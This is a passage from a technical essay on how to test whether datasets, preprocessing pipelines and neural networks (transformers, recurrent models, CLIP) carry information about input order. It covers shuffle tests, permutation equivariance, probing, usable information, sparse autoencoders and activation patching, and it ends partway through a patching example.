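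*Rissanen Data Analysis* (2021) measured how short a description of a dataset's labels could be for someone who already has the inputs, and how much shorter it became when a model that received shuffled words could also put them in order. On MNLI, the description fell from 75% of a baseline length to 50%, and word order shortened it on every GLUE task. A BERT model was about as accurate on MNLI when the premise's words were shuffled, but this is compatible with the MNLI result because a trained model can leave a signal in the data unused. A model's insensitivity to order is therefore weak evidence that order in the data carries no information about the labels.

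### Order in event sequences

Records of purchases or card payments are a likely place to find data with little order signal, since two payments on the same afternoon could often have happened in either order. Surkov, Osin and colleagues (2025), in *How to Model Human Actions Distribution with Event Sequence Data*, predicted the next 32 events in eight datasets. Their main score compares the predicted and actual counts of each type of event and ignores arrangement, with 1 for a perfect match. These are the results for five of the datasets:

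| Data | Sampling from past frequencies | Best next-event model | GRU-Dist | Repeating recent events | Rise in perplexity after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBD (bank transactions) | 0.804 | 0.776 | 0.856 | 0.830 | 1.02× |
| Retail (purchases) | 0.640 | 0.611 | 0.719 | 0.661 | 1.27× |
| Shakespeare (letters) | 0.533 | 0.603 | 0.705 | 0.587 | 5.09× |
| Zvuk (music) | 0.226 | 0.192 | 0.239 | 0.274 | 5.05× |
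| Taobao (online shopping) | 0.197 | 0.223 | 0.178 | 0.257 | 13.00× |

GRU-Dist is a recurrent network trained to predict the share of each event type among upcoming events. It scored highest on five of the eight datasets, and repeating the most recent events scored highest on the other three. Surkov and colleagues conclude that order-free prediction suits banking and retail data.

GRU-Dist, though, leaves out the order of the *future* events. The paper describes its input as a multiset too, but a recurrent network takes in events one at a time, so its predictions may depend on the order of the past events. Sampling from past frequencies is a safer example of an order-free method, because it draws events at random from the person's own history. It involves no training, and it still beat the models that predict one event after another on five of the eight datasets. Those models were at a disadvantage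 because they were trained for a different target, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of order either.

The perplexity ratios in the last column of the table come closer. The ratio of 1.02 for the bank transactions amounts to 0.03 bits per event, and the ratio of 13 for Taobao amounts to 3.7 bits. These figures are rough, since shuffling a whole sequence also changes which event comes next, but they suggest that order adds almost nothing to next-event prediction for the bank transactions and a great deal for Taobao.

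Whether order matters can depend on the prediction target, even within the same kind of data. *EBES* (2024), a benchmark for classifying whole event sequences, trained recurrent networks from scratch with and without shuffling both the training and test data. Shuffling made no significant difference to classification on Taobao, although it had a large effect on predicting Taobao's next event. A claim that a dataset has no order signal is therefore incomplete unless it names the target.

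*EBES* also removed the timestamps before shuffling. If each event keeps its timestamp, the order is still fully recoverable after the rows are shuffled, so the supposedly order-free model gets the same information as the order-aware one.

### What input features lose

Suppose Q, M, Z and C are events that happened at 9:05, 9:20, 9:50 and 10:15, and a pipeline counts events per hour. The model receives {Q, M, Z} followed by {C}. Of the 24 possible orderings of the four events over these times, it can distinguish only four, according to which event falls in the second hour. In general, if $n$ different items fall into bins of sizes $n_1, \dots, n_k$, the number of distinguishable orderings is

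$$\frac{n!}{n_1! \, n_2! \cdots n_k!}.$$

Here that is 24/6 = 4, so the features hold 2 of the original 4.58 bits. Whether the loss matters depends on the time scale of the signal. When Surkov and colleagues shuffled events only within short windows, the score fell sharply for Shakespeare and the music data but hardly at all for most of the bank datasets, so coarse bins would probably do the bank data little harm.

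Pooling, which replaces several vectors with their average or maximum, removes the order of whatever it combines. Averaging over a whole list leaves no order. Averaging the words of each sentence preserves the order of the sentences but discards the order within them, much as shuffling the words inside each sentence would. O'Connor and Andreas found that this kind of shuffling removed 55% of the earlier block's usable information for predicting distant text.

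Truncation removes items along with their order. If the pipeline keeps only the last two letters of Q M Z C, the model receives Z C and cannot tell whether Q came before M. Truncation can also distort a shuffle test. Shuffling the full list before cutting it can change which letters the model receives, so the score may drop because items are missing rather than because their order changed. Shuffling after the cut avoids this.

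Sampling frames from a video can have the same effect. *EvOrderBench* (2026) asks models which of two actions in a video happened first, given a few still frames. Of its 2,316 inputs, 1,127 don't contain enough evidence to decide. In 610 of these, the frames show evidence of both actions but not of their order, so a model has no basis for ordering them. The benchmark deliberately includes such inputs, so these figures don't measure how often ordinary video pipelines lose order.

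Tokenising can also put order into features that look order-free. Suppose a tokeniser has a single token for the pair QM. It then turns Q M Z C into the tokens QM, Z and C, but M Q Z C into M, Q, Z and C, so a model that only counts tokens can tell them apart. For the same reason, shuffling words before splitting them into subwords leaves some order intact. A test of whether order is absent from the input has to compare what the model receives after all preprocessing.

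### Planting a label that depends only on order

When a model gains nothing from order, either the data may lack the signal or the features may have lost it. A researcher can separate the two by planting a signal in the raw data and checking whether it gets through:

1. In each raw sequence, pick two different events that occur once, such as Q and M, and toss a coin to decide which goes first. Swap the events but leave the timestamps in place, so that the pipeline cannot sort them back.
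2. Label the sequence 1 if Q comes before M and 0 otherwise. Because of the coin toss, the multiset carries no information about the label.
3. Process the sequences exactly as for the real task, with the same bins, cut-offs and tokeniser.
4. Train a fresh model, with the same architecture, settings and number of examples as the original, to predict the label.
5. Train another copy on the least processed version of the data that the architecture accepts, and an order-free model on the processed data.

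The order-free model should score 50%, and a higher score suggests a leak. If the fresh model learns the label from the minimally processed data but not from the pipeline's output, the features are inadequate. If it fails on both, the problem lies in the architecture or the training, and the test can't show whether the pipeline preserves order. If it succeeds on both, the pipeline preserves this kind of order, and a lack of signal in the data becomes a better explanation for the null result on the real task.

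With the hourly bins above, the fresh model should reach 75% accuracy. Q and M fall in different hours in half of the 24 orderings, so the model can get those right and guess on the rest. Repeating the test with different gaps between the two events would show how close they must be for the pipeline to lose their order.

A researcher can detect some losses of order information without training a model, by running both versions of a sequence, with Q first and with M first, through the pipeline and comparing the resulting arrays. If the arrays are identical, no model can distinguish the two versions. If they differ, a model could in principle do so, and the training test shows whether this one does.

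A planted label is usually much easier to learn than a real target, because order determines it completely. Flipping the label at random in 37% of the sequences leaves order with only about 0.05 bits of information about it. If the fresh model no longer learns the label, the test can't rule out real signals of that size. It also can't rule out signals in other order variables, so a label based on precedence should be accompanied by others, such as whether the two events are neighbours. (Planting a signal directly in a network's activations is a separate test, which checks the search methods and not the pipeline.)

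The nearest published precedents use a simulated pendulum, whose motion depends on time by construction. *MLEM* (2024) shuffled the inputs of models pretrained on event sequences. Performance hardly changed on most datasets but fell on the pendulum data, where the task was to predict the pendulum's length. *EBES* also found a clear drop on some datasets, including the pendulum one. These results show that the models can use order when it matters. But the pendulum data were not bank records put through a bank's preprocessing, so the results don't show that the features in the other datasets preserve order.

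### Attention without positions

The architecture can remove order even if the features contain it. This has been proved for a transformer with neither position embeddings nor a mask. Let $X$ be a matrix whose rows are the token vectors. Rearranging the tokens means multiplying $X$ on the left by a permutation matrix $P$, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. The transpose $P^\top$ undoes the rearrangement, so $P^\top P$ is the identity matrix.

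An attention layer first computes a score for every pair of tokens,

$$A = \frac{X W_q (X W_k)^\top}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $W_q$ and $W_k$ are learned matrices and $d$ is a constant. Replacing $X$ with $PX$ turns the scores into $P A P^\top$. They are the same numbers with rows and columns rearranged, because each score depends only on the vectors of the two tokens.

Next, the softmax function converts each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It treats every entry in a row alike, so the weights $S = \text{softmax}(A)$ become $P S P^\top$. The layer then uses these weights to average the tokens' value vectors, $X W_v$:

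$$(P S P^\top)(P X W_v) = P S (P^\top P) X W_v = P (S X W_v).$$

The output is the original output with its rows rearranged. The layer's remaining operations process each row separately and identically, so they preserve this property. Dufter and colleagues give the argument for one layer, and *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) extends it by induction. If a layer's input is rearranged by $P$, its output is too, and that output is the next layer's input. The whole network is therefore permutation-equivariant.

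Pooling makes it invariant. If $Z$ is the final matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ a column of ones, the average over tokens after rearrangement is

$$\tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}^\top P Z = \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}^\top Z,$$

because adding up the rows gives the same total in any order. An alphabetising network that has to work from this average cannot represent the order of its input, whatever its training. This proves the absence claim for that network.

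Without pooling, the theorem does not rule out copying. An equivariant transformer that produces one output per token can copy Q M Z C, because each output only has to match its own input token. But it can't reverse a list of three or more letters, because the output for the first token would have to be the last letter, and nothing in the first token's vector marks it as first.

Adding a position embedding to each row invalidates the proof, because the first position's embedding stays in the first row when the tokens move. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) lists position embeddings and masking as two common ways to give a transformer access to order.

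### How a causal mask brings order back

A causal mask stops each token from attending to later ones. It adds a matrix $B$ to the attention scores, with $-\infty$ wherever a token would attend to a later one and 0 elsewhere. The proof would now need $P B P^\top = B$, meaning that reordering the mask's rows and columns by $P$ leaves it unchanged. For a causal mask, this is true only if $P$ leaves every token in place.

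A simple construction shows how a model can get position from the mask. Suppose every list begins with a special start token whose value vector is 1, all other tokens have the value 0, and each token attends equally to itself and everything before it. The start token's output is then 1, the next token's is 1/2 (the average of 1 and 0), and the two after that are 1/3 and 1/4. Each output depends only on how many tokens came before, so it identifies the token's position in the list, and the next layer can combine it with the letters.

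Irie (2025) explains in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* that the order of the complete list isn't available at the last token after one layer. For example, in the lists Q M Z C and M Q Z C, C's first-layer vector is a weighted average over the same four letters, so it is the same for both lists. But the vectors at the first two positions differ. In Q M Z C, Q's vector depends only on Q, and M's depends on both letters. In M Q Z C, M's vector depends only on M, and Q's depends on both. C can draw on these vectors in the second layer, so its own vector can differ between the lists.

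A single layer's output at the last position is the same for all permutations that leave the last token in place. Irie writes that it is the same for every permutation, but the last token's own vector also enters the calculation. For Q M Z C, one layer can therefore distinguish four groups of orderings at the last position, by their final letter. Two layers can distinguish all 24 orderings, but they don't always do so. If every value matrix $W_v$ is zero, attention adds nothing to any token's vector, so the network ignores earlier tokens however many layers it has.

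Researchers found early on that trained language models do exploit this. Irie traces the result to work he and his colleagues published in 2019 on models with 12 to 42 layers. Haviv and colleagues brought it to wider attention in 2022, with larger models and more analysis. These are the perplexities they report for models with 1.3 billion parameters that predict the next token, and for models that, like BERT, fill in hidden words and have no causal mask:

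| Position information | Next-token prediction | Filling in hidden words |
|---|---|---|
| none | 13.10 | 147.18 |
| learned embeddings | 13.05 | 4.06 |
| sinusoidal embeddings | 12.93 | 4.07 |
| ALiBi (lowers attention scores with distance) | 12.51 | 4.00 |

Removing the position embeddings raised perplexity by 0.05 with the mask and multiplied it by 36 without the mask, as one would expect from the equivariance proof.

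Haviv and colleagues also trained probes to predict each token's position from its vector. In the next-token model without position embeddings, the probe did no better than chance at the start of the network, but position became recoverable within four layers. By the middle layers, the probe was about as accurate as on the model with learned embeddings, although its predictions were less precise for tokens later in the text. When they shuffled the tokens before a randomly chosen one, the average loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11. They take this as proof that the model uses its position information. Some of the rise may be due to unfamiliar input, as in other shuffle tests, but the loss would not have risen if the order of earlier tokens had no effect on the model's output.

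### What later work adds

Haviv and colleagues conjectured that the mask lets a model count the tokens before each position. The construction with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 proves that suitable weights exist, but training may produce a different solution. Zuo and colleagues trained small causal transformers without position embeddings on tasks that require order, such as reversing a string of digits, and the models generally reached more than 90% accuracy. According to an earlier theory, such models store position in the variance of each token's vector, which tends to shrink as more tokens enter the average. In the trained networks, variance was an unreliable indicator of position, and in one example the last layer showed the opposite trend. The similarity between neighbouring tokens' vectors was a better indicator.

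*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) trained models on data in which position mattered. With position embeddings, the models learned to favour the beginning or the end of a sequence, whichever the data required. With only a causal mask, they learned to favour the beginning but not the end. The paper concludes that the mask mainly creates a bias towards early tokens and doesn't substitute for position embeddings. A causal model without position embeddings may therefore represent some order variables well and others poorly, so a search for order in such a model should test several variables.

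Two theoretical papers look at how much computation is possible without position embeddings. *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* (2026) describes each attention head as a running summary that the model reads at each token before adding that token to it. No function in the description receives a position number, so any information about order has to come from what the summary contained when the model read it. *Rethinking the Role of Positional Encoding* (2026) considers transformers in which each token can draw only on a fixed-length window of recent tokens. It proves that they are Turing complete, meaning that they could in principle run any computer program, even when the model summarises each window without regard to order. For example, with the list Q M Z C and a window of two letters, the summaries are {Q, M}, {M, Z} and {Z, C}. Each summary is unordered, but Q drops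 out before M, which shows that Q came first.

Leaving out position embeddings is therefore not evidence that a causal language model lacks information about order. The same is true of the recurrent letter networks, because they process each letter in a state that depends on the earlier ones.

### Checking every permutation

If the architecture lets order affect the output, a researcher can test whether a trained network is nevertheless invariant to order by running it on every ordering of a short input. The four-letter input Q M Z C requires 24 runs, a list of six different letters requires 720, and a list of ten requires about 3.6 million. The researcher should compare the output probabilities across runs, not just the top answers.

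Computers round the results of additions, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add. Even an architecture that is exactly invariant to input order can therefore give slightly different outputs for different orderings. Ou and colleagues trained a version of their word-ordering network whose encoder had no position embeddings. Its BLEU score had a standard deviation of 0.05 across ten shuffles of the same test sentences, compared with 0.13 for the version with position embeddings. They attribute the variation in the version without position embeddings to rounding.

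The check therefore needs a tolerance, but a large tolerance could hide a real effect of order. Repeating the runs with 64-bit instead of 32-bit numbers helps to distinguish rounding error from a real effect, because it makes each rounding error about 500 million times smaller while a real effect stays roughly the same size.

The alphabetising network can be checked completely on short lists. There are 475,254 lists of one to four letters, counting those with repeated letters, and a small network can process them all. If every rearrangement of a list gives the same output within the tolerance, this establishes the invariance claim for lists of up to four letters without statistics. There are about 309 million lists of six letters alone, and a complete check is not feasible for ordinary text. Testing a sample of orderings gives much weaker evidence, because a network may treat 23 of the 24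 orderings of four different letters alike and respond differently to the last.

Even a complete check doesn't cover longer lists. A network could treat the first four places alike but distinguish the fifth, or make order-dependent errors only on long lists. The check also covers only the values that the researcher compared, so the activations could still encode order even if the output doesn't change with it. Applying the same check to the encoder's 64 numbers would show whether they change with order, but not which order variables they contain or how easily a decoder could recover those variables.

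## Decoding order from activations

Researchers train a probe on a network's activations to find out what information about order they contain, and in what form. A probe that predicts order correctly on new lists is good evidence that the activations carry order information. A failed probe is much harder to interpret, because the researcher may have searched for the wrong variable, looked in the wrong place, or chosen a probe that couldn't decode the information.

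### A probe for precedence

To test whether the alphabetising network's activations carry information about which of Q and M came first, a researcher freezes the network so that training the probe cannot change it. The researcher also chooses which activations the probe will read. In the letter networks, the obvious choice is the encoder's 64-number vector $h$. In a transformer, the researcher must choose which tokens' vectors to give the probe, and usually repeats the experiment for each layer.

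Every list contains Q, M and two other letters, and has a twin with Q and M swapped, such as Q M Z C and M Q Z C. The twins have the same letters but opposite labels, so knowing which letters a list contains doesn't help predict its label. Both twins must be in the same split. If Q M Z C were in the training set and M Q Z C in the test set, a probe that had memorised "these four letters mean Q first" would get the second list wrong, which could hide a real signal.

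To test the probe on new material, the researcher can divide the other 24 letters into two halves, one for the training lists and one for the test lists. Each half gives 66 pairs of companions for Q and M, and each set of four letters has 24 orderings, so each half gives 1,584 lists. A stricter split divides all 26 letters, including Q and M, so that the training lists use 13 letters and the test lists use the other 13. This works well in a transformer, where the probe can receive the vectors of any two tokens and predict which came first. The strict split prevents memorising because a probe can memorise an output for a word only if that word occurs in the training data, as Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*.

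The strict split, in which training and test lists share no letters, may miss order that the network does represent when a single vector stands for the whole list. If the network stores each letter combined with its place, the difference between the vectors for Q M Z C and M Q Z C depends on what Q and M are. A probe that has learned this difference has learned nothing about Z and C, so it might fail even on the copying network, which holds the complete order. Success under this split is therefore stronger evidence that a network represents order than success with shared letters would be, but failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't.

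The simplest probe is a logistic regression. It computes the probability that Q came first as

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $w$ is a set of 64 learned weights, $b$ is a learned constant and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises the average loss, $-\log_2$ of the probability that the probe gives to the right label. Always answering 50% costs 1 bit per list, so a test loss of 0.9 bits means that the probe extracted about 0.1 bits about precedence.

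### Chance, the untrained network and the raw input

Chance is 50% here, and on 1,584 test lists a probe guessing at random would usually score between 47.5% and 52.5%. But beating chance doesn't show that the network learned anything about order. A recurrent network with random weights already updates its state one letter at a time, so a probe may find precedence there too. Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, trained a probe to recover calendar dates from the language model Pythia 1.4B, and it reached an $R^2$ of 0.956 on the network before any training. By contrast, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, could recover most of a sentence's grammatical structure from BERT but not from an untrained network with the same architecture.

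The untrained network also helps test a claim that order is absent. If the probe scores 90% on the untrained encoder and 50% on the trained alphabetiser, it can evidently decode order from vectors of this general kind, and training has either removed the order or changed its form. If it scores 50% on both, the low score on the alphabetiser may be due to a flaw in the probe.

The researcher should also train the same probe on the raw input, written as 104 numbers. Each of the four places gets 26 numbers, all 0 except for a 1 for the letter in that place. A logistic regression can solve this version perfectly by giving Q a weight of −1, −2, −3 or −4 according to its place and M a weight of 1, 2, 3 or 4, so that the sum is positive exactly when Q comes first. If the probe fails, something is wrong with the labels or the training. Success shows that a very simple probe can work out precedence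 from a list that no network has processed. A probe trained only on letter counts should score 50%.

Some researchers subtract the input's contribution instead. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) probed 32 language models for grammatical structure after subtracting each word's input embedding from its later vectors, to reduce the influence of the word's meaning. This is risky when probing for order, because the input embedding may include a position embedding. A probe that fails after the subtraction might have succeeded on the original vectors.

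### Why a failed probe is ambiguous

If the precedence probe scores 50% on the alphabetising network, the activations may still contain a different order variable, such as which letters are neighbours. Training the probe to predict the complete arrangement covers every order variable, but this task is harder and needs more data.

In a transformer, the order may also be in another layer or another token's vector. For example, in a causal transformer without position embeddings, a probe on the last token could not distinguish Q M Z C from M Q Z C after one layer but might after two.

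Too little data can have the same effect. The vectors of a large language model often contain several thousand numbers. A logistic regression with 4,000 weights can generally fit any labels on 1,584 training lists and then do badly on the test lists, even if the vectors encode order.

Finally, the activations may encode order in a form that the probe can't decode. Imagine that two of the 64 numbers, $a$ and $b$, are each either +1 or −1, and that Q came first exactly when they are equal. If all four combinations are equally common, neither number alone is related to whether Q came first. A logistic regression can only add up weighted inputs, so it can do no better than ignore both numbers and predict 50% every time. A probe with one hidden layer can compare them and get every list right.

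Agarwal and colleagues found that low probe scores are a poor guide to what language models can do. They tested whether each model gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Across 32 models, scores from three kinds of grammar probe did not significantly predict overall accuracy on this test. For two grammatical patterns, they also checked whether the probe had recovered the link between words that seemed essential to the choice. Its success matched the model's in only 40–60% of cases. The models may have used the grammatical information in a form that these probes didn't capture, or relied on something else.

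### A bag of words to one reader and not to another

Whether a model appears to represent order can depend heavily on what reads its activations. CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, is an example. One encoder turns an image into a vector, another does the same for a caption, and the model scores the match by the angle between the vectors. Earlier work found that CLIP often fails to distinguish "an orange square and a blue triangle" from "a blue square and an orange triangle". These captions contain the same words in a different order, so the model appeared to treat text as a bag of words.

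In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) asked whether the information was missing from the vectors or only from the comparison. They used artificial scenes, mostly with two objects, and trained a separate linear probe for each kind of object to predict its attribute, such as the cube's colour. The test scenes contained combinations that were not in the probes' training data. They also kept CLIP frozen and trained a single matrix to transform the caption vectors before the comparison.

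| Dataset | CLIP picks the right caption | Probe on image vectors | Probe on caption vectors | Right caption after the linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 0.58 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| PUG:SPAR | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| PUG:SPARE | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Guessing would score 0.50 in the caption task and about 0.12 for the probes (0.25 on PUG:SPAR). PUG:SPAR ties an object's attribute to its position in the picture, which gives probes a shortcut, but PUG:SPARE removes this link and the results hardly change. A linear map cannot add information to a vector, so its success shows that the caption vectors already encoded which colour went with which object. The two encoders stored this information in different directions. The cosine similarity between the probes' weights for images and captions was 0.09 to 0.20 before the linear map and 0.65 to 0.78 after it.

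A negative control may keep the information it is meant to lack. In the same study, Koishigarina and colleagues trained new encoders to report which colours were present without linking them to objects. Probes on these encoders scored 0.66 for images and 0.85 for captions, which the researchers take as confirmation that bag-of-words models lack the structure for binding colours to objects. But a probe that could recover the two colours and not their objects would be right only about half the time, so the caption encoders had probably kept much of the binding, much as the alphabetising networks kept some order.

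### When equal outputs show equal activations

Every probe discards some information about the activations it reads, and Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, explains what this means for claims of absence. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the activations for two inputs, such as Q M Z C and M Q Z C, and let $p$ be the probe. If $p(h_1) \neq p(h_2)$, then $h_1 \neq h_2$, because a function cannot give two outputs for one input. But if $p(h_1) = p(h_2)$, the activations may be the same, or they may be different vectors that the probe maps to the same output. So a probe can prove that a distinction is present, but it can prove that one is absent only if it gives different outputs for any two different activations that the network can produce.

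The precedence probe is far from meeting this condition. Its output depends only on $w \cdot h$, so moving $h$ in any of the 63 directions perpendicular to $w$ leaves the output unchanged. Adding probes helps only if they separate activations that the earlier ones merged. Sixty-four probes that each output one of the 64 numbers would lose no information, but using them amounts to comparing the vectors directly. This comparison can show that two orderings produce the same activations in a small network, but the theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues implies that it will almost always show a difference in causal language models.

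For those models, and for any network whose vectors differ at all, the useful question is how much usable information about order the vectors hold. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the formal definition. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be a family of probes and $Y$ the label. Then

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h),$$

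where $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h)$ is the lowest average loss that any probe in the family can reach from the activations, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest it can reach without them. For the twin lists, $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is 1 bit. In the example with $a$ and $b$, the usable information about precedence is 0 bits for logistic regressions and 1 bit for probes with a hidden layer.

If the activations and the label are independent, usable information about the label is zero for every family of probes. It can also be near zero for a particular family when the two are dependent. For example, a probe that can't decrypt an encrypted text extracts almost nothing from it. A report of a null result therefore has to specify the probe family, as in "logistic regressions extract less than 0.1 bits about precedence from this vector".

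Such a null result also applies only to the layer tested, because later processing can increase usable information even though it cannot increase mutual information. If the next layer multiplies $a$ by $b$, a logistic regression that failed before the multiplication will succeed after it. So a researcher who finds no usable order in layer 3 still has to test layer 4.

Xu and colleagues also bound the error from using a finite sample. With probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, the estimate from $N$ examples differs from the true value by at most

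$$4\,\mathfrak{R}_N + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

$\mathfrak{R}_N$ grows with the flexibility of the probe family, and $B$ is the largest absolute value of the logarithm of a probe's probabilities. If those probabilities stay between 0.1 and 0.9, the second term alone is 0.18 bits at 95% confidence with 10,000 examples, and reducing it to 0.1 bits takes about 33,000 examples. Real errors are usually smaller than this worst-case bound, but a probe trained on a few thousand sentences cannot by itself guarantee that a signal of 0.1 bits is absent.

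### How strong a probe should be

Researchers have long disagreed about which family of probes to use. Critics of strong probes worry that a high score may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the network learned. Hewitt and Liang note that if the activations preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. Defenders of strong probes reply that networks needn't store information in a form that a simple probe can read, so a weak probe will miss some of it.

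Defenders of strong probes have the better case when the claim is that order is absent. Even a strong probe cannot recover order that the activations don't contain, so its success on properly separated test lists refutes the claim. If it fails despite having enough data, that rules out more than a weak probe's failure would. The criticism of strong probes matters for a different claim, that the network has made order explicit. It is therefore sensible to start with a logistic regression, move on to larger probes, and report the result for each.

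Hewitt and Liang used control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, with probes that predicted each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could only memorise the labels. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer did about as well on the real task, at 97.3%, but it scored 92.8% on the control, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points.

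Recent work, such as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still treats selectivity as a standard check, but it has known weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that fixed random labels create an artificial task on which pure memorising is the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a probe that used the language model itself, through a learned prompt, scored 74.48% on a control task with random labels. It looked like the worst probe by selectivity, although other experiments in the paper suggested it was the best. The paper's explanation is that random labels don't guarantee that only the probe can solve the task.

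Selectivity protects against false positives, so it does little to support a claim of absence. A probe too weak to learn anything would pass the control and also fail to find order. Someone arguing for absence should want the probe to do well on a control task, because this shows that it had enough capacity and data to learn something from the activations. But it shows this only for the letters, because the control labels depend only on them.

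A control for order would assign the random labels to positions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did this while probing the states of language models during written reasoning. In one of its controls, all the states at the same position shared one random label, so a probe could succeed only by recovering each state's position in the reasoning. This control was meant to keep position from inflating the scores of other probes. In a search for order, the same control would test for position without assuming that neighbouring positions have similar codes.

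*Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) tries to separate what a model has learned from what the probe has learned by comparing the real labels with labels from an alternative rule that is at least as easy to learn. For the letter lists, the alternative could be which of Q and M comes first when one reads the places in the order 2, 4, 1, 3. If a probe learns ordinary precedence much more easily, the network's code favours the natural order of the places. If it learns both equally easily, the network may have kept only each letter's place. If it fails on both, all the possible explanations for failure on one remain.

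### Counting the effort

Instead of limiting the probe, Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, charge for what it has to learn. Imagine that two people both have the activations and only one has the labels. How many bits must that person send for the other to know every label? In the version called online coding, the sender transmits a first small block of labels without any model. Both people then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to shorten the code for the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue to the end. The total is

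$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i} \log_2 p_i(\text{block}_{i+1} \mid h),$$

where $t_1$ is the size of the first block, $K$ is the number of possible labels and $p_i$ is the probe after $i$ blocks. A probe that learns the rule from few examples gives a short code.

Voita and Titov used the same part-of-speech and control tasks as Hewitt and Liang. On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers reached 97.5% accuracy on the real task and 91.9% on the control. The online code took 96,000 bits for the real labels and 515,000 for the random ones, a much clearer difference than the one in accuracy.

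On average, the saving in bits can't exceed the mutual information between the activations and the labels. A code clearly shorter than 1,584 bits for the 1,584 training lists would therefore show that precedence is present in the activations, but a code of 1,584 bits would not show that it is absent, because the saving is only a lower limit on the information. The code length of each block helps interpret a null result. If the number of bits per list is still falling in the later blocks, the probe needs more data. If every block takes the full one bit per list, there is no sign that more data would help, although the probe may miss a rule like the one for $a$ and $b$ until it has enough examples to learn it.

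### Matching the probe to the part that would read the order

Pimentel and colleagues propose that a probe measuring how much information a component could extract from the activations it receives should have exactly that component's architecture. They tested this on grammatical structure with a randomly initialized probe built like a single attention head. They estimated that English sentences contain an average of 31.2 bits of information about their grammatical structure. The probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT, whereas a more constrained probe of the kind used in earlier work extracted only 23. The constrained probe would therefore underestimate the information available to BERT's attention heads.

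The information a component could extract from a vector is an upper limit on what it does extract. When Pimentel and colleagues examined BERT's own attention heads, none produced weights that closely resembled the grammatical structure. An upper limit is the right kind of measure for a claim of absence, because if no head of this form could extract order from a vector, BERT's actual heads can't be extracting it from that vector either. This covers only a single head reading a single layer, and other parts of the network read the same vectors.

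The letter networks allow a more complete version of this test, because only the decoder uses the encoder's vector. The researcher can freeze the alphabetising network's encoder, attach a new decoder with the original architecture and train it to copy the list. If the new decoder reproduces Q M Z C, the complete order was in principle available to the alphabetising decoder. If it always outputs the right letters but gets their order right only 1 time in 24, order was probably not available to a decoder of this kind. The loss is a more sensitive measure than accuracy, because any drop below 4.58 bits, the loss from guessing among 24 orderings, would show that the decoder had recovered some information about order. Training might miss a solution that exists, so a failure to recover order is evidence that the vector lacks it, but not proof.

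### When a sparse autoencoder has no order feature

Researchers also search activations without choosing a label beforehand. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$\hat h = c + \sum_i f_i d_i.$$

Here $c$ is a constant vector, the $d_i$ are the dictionary's directions, called features, and the $f_i$ are their strengths, most of which are zero for any one input. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. Even if none of the labels mentions order, the network may still represent it.

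This is weak evidence, because the dictionary was not trained to preserve order. Its training rewards a small difference between $h$ and $\hat h$ and a small number of active features. If order accounts for 0.1% of the variation in the activations, leaving it out raises the error by only 0.1% of that variation and may reduce the number of active features. The order is then in the part of $h$ that the dictionary fails to reproduce. The network might also store order as "Q in first place", "Q in second place" and so on, with 104 features for 26 letters and four places. Someone searching for a single precedence feature would find none, and might label each of the 104 features with only its letter.

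Fadnavis and colleagues showed how feature labels can mislead by asking language models how many days lay between two dates. Removing the directions a probe used to read the dates lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points, but removing four other directions reduced it to zero. Sparse-autoencoder features aligned with the probe responded to ideas such as "month of October", while those aligned with the four other directions responded to ideas such as "past 24 hours". A search for features labelled as calendar dates would have found only the first group.

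A more informative check is to train separate precedence probes on the original activations $h$, the reconstruction $\hat h$ and the remainder $h - \hat h$. If order is decodable from $h$ but not from $\hat h$, the dictionary has lost it. If order is decodable from $\hat h$, the dictionary contains it, however its features are labelled. If order is decodable from none of the three, the lack of an order feature adds little evidence beyond the failed probe on $h$.

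## Swapping activations between orderings of the same input

Activation patching tests whether a network uses the order information in its activations, which a probe can't show. The experimenter copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another and checks whether the output changes. When testing for order, the experimenter should use two orderings of the same multiset as inputs, so that they differ only in arrangement.

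### A patch, step by step

The copying network can be run on the lists Q M Z C and M Q Z C. The readout $m$ is the log-probability that the first output letter is Q minus the log-probability that it is M.

1. Run the network on Q M Z C, save its activations and record $m$. Suppose it is 6.
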